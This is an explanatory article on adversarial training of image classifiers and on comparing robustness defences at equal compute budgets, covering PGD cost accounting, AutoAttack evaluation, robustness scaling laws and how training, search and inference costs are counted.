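# Comparing defences against adversarial examples at equal training cost

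## What is adversarial training, and why is it expensive?

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. It is used mostly on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. A classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy that a person can't tell from the original, because someone has shifted the copy's pixel values slightly in directions that raise the network's error. The altered copy is called an adversarial example. In adversarial training, the network learns from adversarial examples, and the training program computes new ones at every step.

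Researchers have proposed many other defences, but most failed when tested against stronger or better-adapted attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, counted adversarial training among the few that nobody had defeated, and many later defences are variants of it. But with the usual settings, adversarial training takes about eleven times as much computation per weight update as ordinary training.

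### Adversarial examples and the threat model

The exact definition of an adversarial example depends on how the distance between images is measured and on a limit ε on that distance. Suppose a classifier correctly assigns image x to class c. An image z is an adversarial example for x if z lies within distance ε of x and the classifier assigns z to any class other than c. The distance measure and the limit together make up the threat model, which defines what the attacker may do.

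Under the usual threat model for small images, the attacker may change every pixel in the image. Each pixel consists of three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue, and the attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8. In symbols, the limit is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$, where δ is the perturbation (the list of all the changes, as fractions of 255) and the norm is the size of the largest change. Papers write this limit as ε = 8, 8/255 or 0.031. The attacker usually also has full access to the network's weights and can calculate which changes do the most damage.

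The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is only 32 by 32 pixels, but that gives an attacker 3,072 numbers to adjust, which is enough to fool an ordinary network. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that an ordinary network classified 95.01% of unaltered test images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked images to 45.84% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 87.25%.

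### A minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

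The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that maximizes the loss for one image and the current weights. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If the worst-case loss for an image is low enough, no allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify it. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses this objective unchanged.

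The inner maximum is the hard part to compute. The loss has many separate peaks as the perturbation varies, so an exact search is impractical. Mądry and colleagues argued that an approximate search is good enough. They ran a simple uphill search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the peaks it reached were far apart but nearly equal in height. A single search from a random start therefore finds a perturbation that raises the loss about as much as most others a gradient-based search would find. They acknowledged that the experiment could not rule out rare, much higher peaks.

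### One weight update with PGD-10

The uphill search is projected gradient descent (PGD), and PGD-K means PGD with K steps. Each step changes the perturbation by the rule

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\big)$$

where α is the step size. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used settings that recur across the literature: ten steps of size 2/255, a limit of 8/255, and batches of 128 images. One weight update then runs like this:

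1. The program draws 128 training images and adds random noise to them, within the limit.
2. It runs the images forward through the network to get the loss, then works backward through all the layers to get the gradient, which shows for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. It moves every value by 2/255 in the harmful direction. Where the total change now exceeds 8/255, it cuts the change back to 8/255.
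4. It repeats the gradient calculation and the move until it has taken ten steps.
5. It runs the finished adversarial images forward and backward once more, now computing the gradient with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

For example, if a value starts with a random change of +3/255 and its gradient stays positive, the change grows to +5/255 and then +7/255. The next step brings it to +9/255, which the program cuts back to +8/255, where it stays. Ten steps of 2/255 add up to 20/255, enough to move a value from one end of the allowed range to the other.

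The attack changes the images in ten steps before the network's weights are updated once. In papers, "training step" usually means the weight update.

The program then discards the perturbations, because they were the worst case only for weights that have since changed. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (Gupta, Dube and Verma, 2020) tested a fully trained network on adversarial examples built from its earlier weights. The network classified those from the first epochs almost as accurately as unaltered images.

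### Why the update costs K + 1 passes

Training compute is naturally measured in passes, where a pass is one forward and one backward computation through the network for one input. An ordinary weight update takes one pass per image. An attack step also takes one, because computing the gradient with respect to the pixels requires going forward and backward through the entire network. K attack steps and the final weight update therefore take K + 1 passes, the figure Shafahi and colleagues give, so PGD-10 takes 11. The attack steps also cannot run in parallel, because each starts from the image the previous step produced.

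The ratio is smaller when measured in wall-clock time. Gupta and colleagues timed ordinary training and PGD-10 training on the same machine for the same number of epochs, and Shafahi and colleagues report comparable times for PGD-7.

| Source | Network | Attack in training | Passes per update | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Clock ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | ResNet-50 | PGD-10 | 11 | 1.1 hours | 6.8 hours | 6.2 |
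| Gupta and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | PGD-10 | 11 | 2.2 hours | 14.7 hours | 6.7 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | WideResNet-32-10 | PGD-7 | 8 | 780 minutes | 5,418 minutes | 6.9 |

Part of the gap probably arises because an attack step needs no gradient for the weights, so software can skip some of the backward pass. Loading and preparing the images also takes time that does not grow with K. An advantage of the pass count is that it does not depend on the machine or the code.

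Some methods make adversarial training faster. Shafahi and colleagues compute the gradients for the image and the weights in one backward pass, update both together, and replay each batch several times to let the perturbation grow. With eight replays, their network reached 46.82% robust accuracy in 785 minutes, about the time of ordinary training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack with a single large step (K = 1), and found that it works for training if the perturbation starts from random noise. An epoch takes as much computation as two ordinary epochs. The method is sensitive to step size, however. Their network's robust accuracy was 46.06% at a step size of 10/255 and zero at 16/255. Multi-step PGD remains the usual reference point for new defences.

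### How researchers measure robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the limit. Some papers report robust error instead, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. Nobody can try every allowed perturbation, so the published figure depends on the attack, and a weak attack gives a figure that is too high. Mądry and colleagues measured one CIFAR-10 network at 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The true value is at most the lowest figure any attack produces, so researchers often train with PGD-10 and test with 20 to 100 steps.

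More steps do not always make PGD more effective. Croce and Hein traced many of its failures to its fixed step size and its loss function. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. In one case, they divided a network's output scores by a constant, which does not change its classifications, and PGD then found far more adversarial examples.

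Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two are improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the classification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 modified images. A test image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. AutoAttack has since become the common test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that lists AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences.

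### Epochs, learning rates and checkpoints

An epoch covers every training image once, or a fixed number of images when researchers mix in synthetic ones. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, an epoch has 391 weight updates. PGD-10 adds ten attack steps for each batch, or 3,910 per epoch.

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update. It usually starts high and ends low, and the most common schedule in this literature lowers it in two sudden drops, halfway and three quarters of the way through training. Rice and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, starting at a rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

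The program saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy, and the last checkpoint is the model at the end of training. Robust overfitting means that robust accuracy falls on test images while still rising on training images. In the main CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, the best checkpoint had 56.8% robust accuracy and the last had 48.6%.

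### The networks and the TRADES baseline

The experiments repeatedly use two families of network, both based on the residual network (ResNet), in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. PreAct-ResNet-18 is the small one, with 18 layers; "PreAct" refers to the order of operations inside a block. WideResNets have many more channels per layer. WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as its base design, and WideResNet-34-10 is a deeper version. Network size affects robust accuracy. With plain PGD training, Rice and colleagues reached 53.3% robust accuracy at the best checkpoint of PreAct-ResNet-18 and 56.8% with a WideResNet, which needed two graphics cards instead of one. A gap of that size between two published defences may therefore come from the networks alone.

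Besides plain PGD training, the most common baseline is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). Its loss has one term that rewards correct labels on unaltered images and another that penalises any difference between the network's predictions for an image and for its attacked copy. The attack looks for the perturbation that makes this difference largest. The difference is measured by the KL divergence, which is a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) explains. A weight, 1/λ, sets the balance between the terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 6, robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 49.14% to 56.61% and ordinary accuracy fell from 88.64% to 84.92%. Updating the network requires gradients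 through both the unaltered and the attacked image, which adds about one pass to the K + 1.

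## Why should defences be compared at the same cost?

Suppose a new defence takes twice as many passes per weight update as plain adversarial training, and its robust accuracy is two points higher. The new idea may explain the gain, but so may the extra computation. The old method might also have gained two points if the researchers had given it the same number of passes, with a larger network or more training images. Finding out requires training the old method with the larger compute budget, a run called a budget-matched baseline.

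Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) note in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% for the network of Mądry and colleagues to 71% in 2023. Researchers changed the loss, the network and the training data over those years, but the best models are also often very large networks that industrial labs trained with large budgets. The 27-point gain comes partly from the ideas and partly from the compute, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

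More compute does not always help, because robust overfitting can make the later epochs of a long run harmful. A fair baseline therefore needs both the extra compute and a sensible way to use it.

### Three fair designs

Researchers can train each method with the same amount of compute and compare robust accuracy, or fix a target accuracy and compare the compute each method needs to reach it. They can also train each method with several amounts of compute and plot accuracy against compute.

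Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, compared their networks with the previous record holder, a WideResNet-70-16 that Wang and colleagues had trained to 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the same training compute, a WideResNet less than a third of the size reached 71.59%. In a separate comparison, they matched the old record with 20% less compute. They used the same training method as Wang and colleagues and mainly changed how they divided the compute, choosing a smaller network and more images, although their synthetic images may also have been slightly better. So a baseline can gain almost a percentage point with the same training compute and no new defence, just from a better choice of network size and number of images.

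A comparison at a single budget can still mislead if the curves cross. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Training budget | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 48% | 44% |
| 10 hours | 51% | 49% |
| 20 hours | 53% | 53% |
| 40 hours | 54% | 56% |

A comparison at 10 training hours puts A two points ahead, and one at 40 hours puts B two points ahead. Both comparisons are fair, but neither shows that one method is better in general. Comparing the hours needed to reach a fixed accuracy has the same weakness. A reaches 51% in 10 hours and B in about 14, but A needs 40 hours to reach 54% and B needs only about 25. The curves show all of this, but producing them takes 75 training hours per method.

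### How much robust accuracy compute buys

If extra compute bought almost nothing, unequal budgets would hardly matter. Two studies of CIFAR-10 measured how much it buys.

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 models, which took more than ten thousand GPU hours. They combined two losses (plain adversarial training and TRADES), four sizes of WideResNet, two activation functions, five attack lengths from 1 to 10 steps, and training sets with or without a million synthetic images. Training lasted either 100 epochs or 400 epochs with averaging of the weights. They sorted the runs into 19 bands of training compute, took the best AutoAttack result in each band and fitted a power law:

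$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

FLOPs are floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a training run performs. Accuracy grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.01, so ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or 1.023. A model at 60% would rise to about 61.4%. Carbon emissions grew with an exponent of 0.95, so the same increase in compute multiplies emissions by almost nine.

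The fit is rough. It explains about three quarters of the variation (R² = 0.76), and the paper gives the exponent to only one significant digit. Putting raw FLOPs into the formula gives accuracies far above the 60.14% of the best model in the study, so the formula is useful only for showing that the exponent is small. Models trained with one of the recipes also fell short of its published results, and the study ran each recipe only once.

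The same 320 models show that how much a technique helps can depend on the training budget. Without synthetic images, the choice of loss and whether weights were averaged made a large difference to robust accuracy. With synthetic images, these differences shrank and network size mattered more. A new loss that beats the baseline on the 50,000 original images may therefore have a smaller lead in a larger run.

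Bartoldson and colleagues modelled network size and data separately. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. For synthetic images as good as real ones, their fitted law is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where L is the TRADES loss on test images, N the number of weights and D the number of training images. Doubling N shrinks the first term by about 15%, and doubling D does almost the same to the second. The last term stays at 0.48 however large the run becomes. Training compute is close to 7,822 × N × D, so the best way to spend a larger budget is to increase both at about the same rate. Ten times the compute then removes about a quarter of the loss above 0.48.

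To convert loss into accuracy, they fitted a straight line to their own runs: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. With unlimited compute and perfect synthetic data, the law predicts a loss of 0.48, which corresponds to a ceiling of 90% accuracy. The ceiling is lower with real generators, whose image quality they measured by FID. This is a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero for a perfect generator. The best generator they used scored 1.65, and at that quality the fitted values give a ceiling of about 84%, with robust accuracy of about 70% at $10^{20}$ FLOPs, 73% at $10^{21}$ and 76% at $10^{22}$. These figures are for a 40-step PGD attack, which usually leaves accuracy about one point higher than AutoAttack does.

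The ceiling may partly reflect the test images. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%. Some attacked images no longer showed the labelled object clearly, and others seemed to show a different one. Three people are a small sample, but their accuracy is consistent with the fitted ceiling.

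Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network would need about $10^{30}$ FLOPs to reach this human level, even with unlimited data. That would take 25,000 H100 graphics processors about 3,000 years. The estimate extrapolates far beyond their largest run, which used a little over $10^{21}$ FLOPs. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) tested ways of fitting scaling laws on language and vision-language models, predicting results at only 20 times the compute of the largest runs in the fit. No combination of methods was best on both kinds of model, and the predictions depended heavily on design choices. Bartoldson and colleagues' law is much more trustworthy near the budgets that researchers actually use, where they used it to find better training settings.

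### Converting a gain into a saving

A curve of accuracy against compute also allows researchers to express a gain in accuracy as a saving in compute. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, did this for a preprocessor that adds random noise to each image and then smooths it with a filter that preserves edges. They put the preprocessor in front of adversarially trained WideResNets and fitted a straight line to AutoAttack accuracy A:

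$$A = a \log_{10}(\text{FLOPs}) + b$$

For earlier defences they found a = 4.21 and b = −14.98, and for their own models a = 3.25 and b = 8.53. Solving for the compute gives

$$\text{FLOPs} = 10^{(A-b)/a}$$

At 74% robust accuracy, the line for earlier defences gives $10^{21.1}$ FLOPs and the line for the preprocessor gives $10^{20.1}$, a saving of about ten times. Stalder and colleagues report a smaller saving of roughly two to eight times. Their coefficients match their measured accuracies only with logarithms to base 10, but their conversion formula uses powers of e. That formula gives a saving of 2.7 times at 74%, which appears to be an understatement.

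The conversion rests on several assumptions:

- Every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points at any budget. This can't hold for long, because the line for earlier defences passes 100% at about $10^{27}$ FLOPs, and Bartoldson and colleagues expect a plateau well below that.
- The models on each line form one family. The earlier defences come from several papers with different losses, networks and data, so a poorly planned run lowers the line and makes the newcomer look cheaper.
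- The accuracies are precise. The lines are so flat that an error of one point changes the estimated compute by a factor of 1.7 on one line and 2.0 on the other.
- The same test is equally hard for both kinds of model.

The last assumption is doubtful for a preprocessor that adds random noise, because noise can hide the gradient from the attack without making the network more robust. Stalder and colleagues concede that some of their gain may come from this effect. Their largest model scored 74.32% under standard AutoAttack but 73.00% under a version that averages over the noise. On the line for earlier defences, gaining those 1.32 points takes twice the compute, so the stronger attack halves the model's apparent saving.

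The two lines would also cross at about 88%, beyond which the earlier defences would need less training. However, no model has come near 88%, and the slopes are too uncertain to tell whether or where the lines cross.

The line for earlier defences gives a third estimate of what compute buys, next to the two scaling studies:

| Source | Starting accuracy | Gain from twice the compute | Gain from ten times the compute |
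|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues | 60% | 0.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 73% | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Stalder and colleagues, earlier defences | any | 1.3 points | 4.2 points |

Debenedetti and colleagues probably found the smallest effect because they never used more than a million synthetic images, while the other estimates include runs in which the data grew along with the compute. By all three estimates, a half-point gain from a defence that doubles the training compute is very weak evidence for the defence, because the baseline could probably have gained as much with the same compute. A five-point gain from doubling the compute is far more than the extra compute alone would explain, provided that the baseline was already using its own compute well.

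### What RobustBench records

*RobustBench* (2020), which introduced the leaderboard, says the goal is to identify the most successful ideas in training robust models. A ranking by accuracy alone can't do that, because a model may score higher due to more training compute rather than a better idea. Debenedetti and colleagues, three of whom had helped create RobustBench, wrote in 2023 that none of the popular robustness benchmarks took training cost into account.

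The top scores on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard have risen slowly since then. Stalder and colleagues report that the best earlier result without post-processing (changes to a network after training) was 73.71%, from Bartoldson and colleagues. They rank their own 74.32% second under AutoAttack. The two models differ by 0.6 points, but the accuracy column does not show that one was trained on 500 million synthetic images and the other on 50 million.

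### A retest of efficient training methods

The same problem arises in research on language models, with methods meant to save compute. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) retested six of these methods on two language models, BERT and T5, with training budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours. Two methods skip or reuse layers of the network, two select the most useful training examples, and two are new optimizers, which are rules for updating the weights. They tuned the settings of every method, and compared runs from different machines by multiplying the number of weight updates by the time one update takes on a reference machine. With the 24-hour budget, none of the six clearly beat the ordinary baseline on the tasks used to test the finished models.

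Kaddour and colleagues trace many of the earlier claims to the learning rate. Suppose the baseline and a faster method both train for 100,000 updates, and the faster method finishes in 15 hours instead of 20. If a paper compares them at 15 hours, the faster method has completed its schedule, but the baseline's learning rate is still high. Networks usually perform best only after the learning rate has dropped, so the baseline looks worse than it would after a 15-hour run with its own schedule. For the same reason, a fair curve of accuracy against training time needs a separate run for each training time, with a schedule that ends at that time, rather than checkpoints from one long run.

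Their T5 results contain a real pair of crossing curves. Layer stacking trains a shallow network first and then copies its layers to make a deeper one. The scores measure how closely the model's answers match reference answers, and higher is better:

| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 31.5 | 34.4 | 38.0 |

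On T5, layer stacking led the baseline by 4.7 points at 6 hours but trailed it by 0.6 at 24, and both gaps exceeded the spread between repeated runs. On GLUE, one of the two sets of language tasks for BERT, it started slightly behind and finished 1.1 points ahead, although that lead was no larger than the spread of the baseline's own runs. A paper that tested only T5 for 6 hours would have reported a large gain.

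### Objections to equal budgets

A company choosing among finished models may care only about how robust they are, and a leaderboard without costs serves it well. A company that trains its own model has more reason to compare defences at the same cost, because even a generous budget has a limit and the company must choose between a new method and a larger run of an old one. Attention to cost can also produce the most robust model. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%, three points above the previous record, with a standard training method. They worked out how to divide compute between network and data, then used more compute.

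A fixed budget may also be unfair to a method that needs long training to perform well. The T5 results support this, since the baseline improved slowly at first and would have lost at 6 hours. The result at 6 hours is still correct for anyone who has only 6 hours, but it would be a mistake to generalise from it. Researchers who believe that their method needs longer training can give both methods the longer budget, as long as they protect the baseline from robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues found that stopping plain adversarial training early matched the gains of many later methods, so judging a long baseline run by its last checkpoint would exaggerate the new method's advantage.

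The choice of compute budget is partly arbitrary, but the two most natural choices are the compute researchers usually use to train the baseline and the compute used to train the new method. If a defence doubles the compute needed for training, matching the first budget means halving its training, and matching the second means giving the baseline twice as much compute. If the same method performs clearly better at both budgets, the exact choice between them probably matters little. If a different method performs better at each, the paper should report both results.

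## How is the cost of a defence counted?

To halve or double a training budget, researchers first need a figure for it. For adversarial training, the figure is a product of a few settings:

$$\text{training cost} = n \times E \times (K+1) \times c$$

where n is the number of images in an epoch, E the number of epochs, K the number of attack steps per weight update, and c the cost of one pass.

Rice and colleagues trained with PGD-10 on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for 200 epochs. Each image takes 11 passes per epoch, so the full run takes 110 million. The attack uses 100 million of these, and the weight updates use the other 10 million, the same number that ordinary training would need. TRADES takes about 12 passes per image per epoch, so the same run would need about 120 million.

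There are several ways to cut the total roughly in half, and they differ in how often the network's weights change:

| Setting | Passes | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| 200 epochs, PGD-10, batches of 128 | 110 million | 78,200 |
| 100 epochs | 55 million | 39,100 |
| Half the images | 55 million | 39,200 |
| PGD-5 | 60 million | 78,200 |
| Batches of 256 | 110 million | 39,200 |

PGD-5 saves slightly less than half of the passes because it still needs the pass for the weight update. Larger batches halve the number of updates but don't reduce the number of passes.

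Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning*, use the same product of passes, images and epochs, and they measured how training time depends on the number of images. They trained PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a single-step attack and discarded part of the training set at the third epoch. Training took about 30 minutes with no images discarded and about 18 minutes with half discarded. The time fell linearly as they discarded more images, but extending that line to zero images leaves about six minutes. Some of this is the early epochs, which still used every image, and the rest is probably work that does not depend on the number of images.

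### Passes, FLOPs, GPU hours and memory

The formula does not specify a unit for c. Setting c to 1 gives the cost in passes, and the other common units are FLOPs and GPU hours. Peak memory, the most GPU memory a run uses at any moment, is a separate limit.

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Attack steps and weight updates, on any machine | Network size, and work outside the network |
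| FLOPs | All the arithmetic, including the effect of network size | Idle processors and time spent moving data |
| GPU hours | Everything that takes time on the stated hardware | Comparability with other hardware and software |
| Peak memory | Whether the run fits on a given graphics card | How long the run takes |

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue for counting FLOPs because the processor, software and batching can change the running time by orders of magnitude while the computation stays the same. FLOPs, unlike passes, also allow comparison between networks of different sizes, since one pass through a WideResNet takes far more computation than one through PreAct-ResNet-18.

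Even the FLOP count depends on how the program computes the gradients. A backward pass takes about twice the FLOPs of a forward pass, so the two together equal about three forward passes. An attack step can skip the weight gradients, which take about half of the backward FLOPs, and then equals only about two forward passes. A PGD-10 update therefore equals 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 forward passes, against 3 for an ordinary update. The ratio is 7.7, whereas computing the weight gradients at every attack step would make it 11. The lower ratio is closer to the wall-clock ratios of 6.2 and 6.7 that Gupta and colleagues measured.

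For a network whose forward computation takes one billion FLOPs, the 110-million-pass run takes 3.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs if every pass computes the weight gradients and 2.3 × 10¹⁷ if the attack steps skip them. A paper that reports FLOPs should therefore state which count it uses.

Measuring cost in GPU hours can give a different result from both counts. *Batch-in-Batch* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) copies each training batch several times and starts the attack on each copy from a different perturbation. It then trains on a selection of the results, such as only the images the network misclassifies. With four copies and N-FGSM, a single-step attack with a noisy start, one training step on PreAct-ResNet-18 took only about twice as long as with plain N-FGSM.

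The number of passes grows by more than the running time. Plain N-FGSM takes two passes per image. With four copies, the attack alone takes four, and the selection and weight update require more. Wu and colleagues attribute the short running time to the processor attacking all the copies at once, and to the selected batch shrinking late in training, when the network misclassifies fewer images. The smaller batch reduces computation, but the parallel attack only uses capacity that would otherwise be idle, so a larger network that already keeps the processor busy would probably benefit less.

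A baseline matched on step time would therefore get twice as many epochs as before, and one matched on passes would get more. Counting passes also leaves out some training time. Wu and colleagues spread the starting perturbations more evenly than random noise does. This takes no pass through the network, but it lengthened each step by about 5% with N-FGSM and 1% with PGD-10.

They report step times but not memory, and four copies probably need close to four times as much memory during the attack. Most of the memory used in training holds the outputs of the network's layers, which the program must keep until the backward computation has used them. Someone with a smaller graphics card could attack the copies one after another, with the same number of passes, but would lose the time advantage. PGD-10 takes eleven times as many passes as ordinary training but needs about as much memory at the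 same batch size, because it frees the stored outputs after every attack step.

The best unit depends on the comparison. For two methods on the same network and the same machine, GPU hours are usually the best choice, because they include time spent on work that nobody thought to count. FLOPs or passes are safer for comparisons across papers. A method whose advantage comes from using idle capacity needs both GPU hours and a count of FLOPs or passes.

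### What an epoch count leaves out

Many papers give only the number of epochs, which doesn't determine the number of passes or weight updates. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) trained a network of coupled oscillators, units that pull their neighbours towards a common direction, without adversarial examples. They trained it for 400 epochs without labels and another 400 with them, four times as many epochs as in the PGD-10 run above. In the first stage, each image and two altered copies went through three parallel streams, which takes at most three passes. Training therefore took at most 400 × 3 + 400 = 1,600 passes per image, fewer than the 2,200 for 200 epochs of PGD-10.

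That does not prove that the method uses less compute, since a pass through the oscillator network takes a different amount of compute from a pass through a ResNet. Habibi and colleagues report far fewer training FLOPs than for typical adversarially trained models, but they present this as context rather than a matched comparison, because the architectures, data and training procedures differ.

Adding generated images to the training set makes the word "epoch" ambiguous. Suppose a researcher adds a million of them to the 50,000 originals and trains for 400 epochs. If an epoch covers the entire collection, the network processes 420 million images. If an epoch means 50,000 images drawn from the mixture, it processes 20 million. A paper would report either run as "400 epochs", although the first takes 21 times as much computation.

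Using generated images also adds the computation needed to train the generator and run it. Sampling alone can take a lot of computation, because the usual generators build an image in many steps. If a generator needs 30 forward computations per image and its network is about as large as the classifier, a million images take 30 million forward computations, or 10 million passes. That is nearly a tenth of the 110-million-pass run, not counting the generator's training.

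The compute needed to generate images depends on the number of distinct images, and the compute needed for training depends on how many images the network processes in total. The largest CIFAR-10 run that Habibi and colleagues cite used 300 million distinct images and processed 500 million in total. If both methods in a comparison use the same generated images, the compute for generating them cancels out. If only the new method uses them, its budget should include that compute, or the baseline should be trained on them too.

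Some methods need a teacher, a robust network trained beforehand whose outputs a second network, the student, learns to imitate. The training compute for such a method should include the teacher's training as well as the student's. If each takes 110 million passes, the total is at least 220 million, plus a forward computation through the teacher for each image it labels. A baseline with the same budget could train for 400 epochs, or use a network that needs twice the compute per pass.

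Choosing the best checkpoint also takes compute. Testing the model after each of 200 epochs with PGD-20 on 10,000 images adds 40 million passes, more than a third as many as the training run uses. Researchers can reduce this by testing on fewer images or with fewer steps, and the extra compute doesn't affect the comparison if both methods use the same procedure.

### Search budget

Most published models are the best of several attempts. Habibi and colleagues list ten configurations of their method, with different oscillator dimensions, numbers of internal steps and training lengths. The ten runs took 5,100 epochs in total, including 800 for the best model. That model reached 76.63% robust accuracy, while six of the other nine stayed below 5%.

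Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, recommend reporting results as a function of the search budget. The natural quantity is the best accuracy a researcher can expect after trying n randomly chosen settings. If V is the accuracy of one random setting, this is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_v v\,\big(P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\big)$$

where the expression in brackets is the probability that v is the highest of the n results. Applied to the ten configurations of Habibi and colleagues, with repeats allowed, the formula gives:

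| Settings tried | Expected best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1% |
| 2 | 41.0% |
| 5 | 62.7% |
| 10 | 72.0% |

This case is extreme because most of the configurations fail almost completely and researchers rarely choose settings at random. The curve would be much flatter for a method that works with almost any setting. But a paper that tries ten settings for its own method and one for the baseline gives its method an advantage, and the cost of the final runs does not include the extra tuning.

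Equal search budgets are also harder to define than equal training budgets. The usual settings for PGD-10 come from years of work by other groups, so a baseline that copies them has an advantage over a new method with no such history. A reasonable compromise is to start the baseline from its published settings and then give both methods the same compute for further tuning. Retuning matters most when the training budget changes, since a learning rate chosen for 200 epochs may work poorly for 100.

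### Training cost and inference cost

Inference means running a trained model on new images. An adversarially trained classifier needs no more computation at inference than an ordinary one of the same design, because it still runs one forward pass per image. Other defences move some of the computation from training to inference, and some papers compare defences with only one of the two held equal.

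*GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares defences at nearly equal inference FLOPs. Its method starts with a ResNet-18 whose blocks have a quarter of their usual internal width and widens selected blocks during training. It also adds a stabilising term to the loss, which smooths training around the most vulnerable images. The chosen model needs 1.009 times the inference FLOPs of a standard ResNet-18 and has 21% fewer weights. Its robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 56.94%, compared with 51.70% for plain adversarial training.

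The ratio of 1.009 does not measure training compute. The narrow network reduces the compute needed for the early epochs, but the stabilising term increases it for every epoch, so the whole run could take more or less compute than the baseline's. The stabilising term also provides most of the gain. Ye and colleagues reached 56.05% by adding it to an unchanged ResNet-18, which accounts for 4.35 of the 5.24 points. That model uses exactly as much compute at inference as the baseline, however much the term added to training. A longer or larger run of plain adversarial training might recover some of those points.

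*A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence whose extra computation happens at inference. An encoder compares each small patch of the image with 500 stored patterns and keeps the 50 strongest matches. It drops 95% of these at random and reduces the rest to little more than their signs. A decoder turns the result back into an array the size of the image, and an ordinary classifier labels it. The network trains only on unaltered images, so training doesn't require computing attacks. At test time, the defence processes each image ten times and averages the outputs, because a single run discards too much information.

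A defence that reduces training computation but adds computation at test time saves computation overall only if the model classifies few enough images. Suppose a defence takes as much computation to train as ordinary training, which saves 100 million passes compared with PGD-10, but needs ten forward computations per test image instead of one. If each pass counts as three forward computations, the saving is 300 million forward computations. The nine extra computations per image use it up after about 33 million images. A research model may never classify that many, but a popular online service could do so within days.

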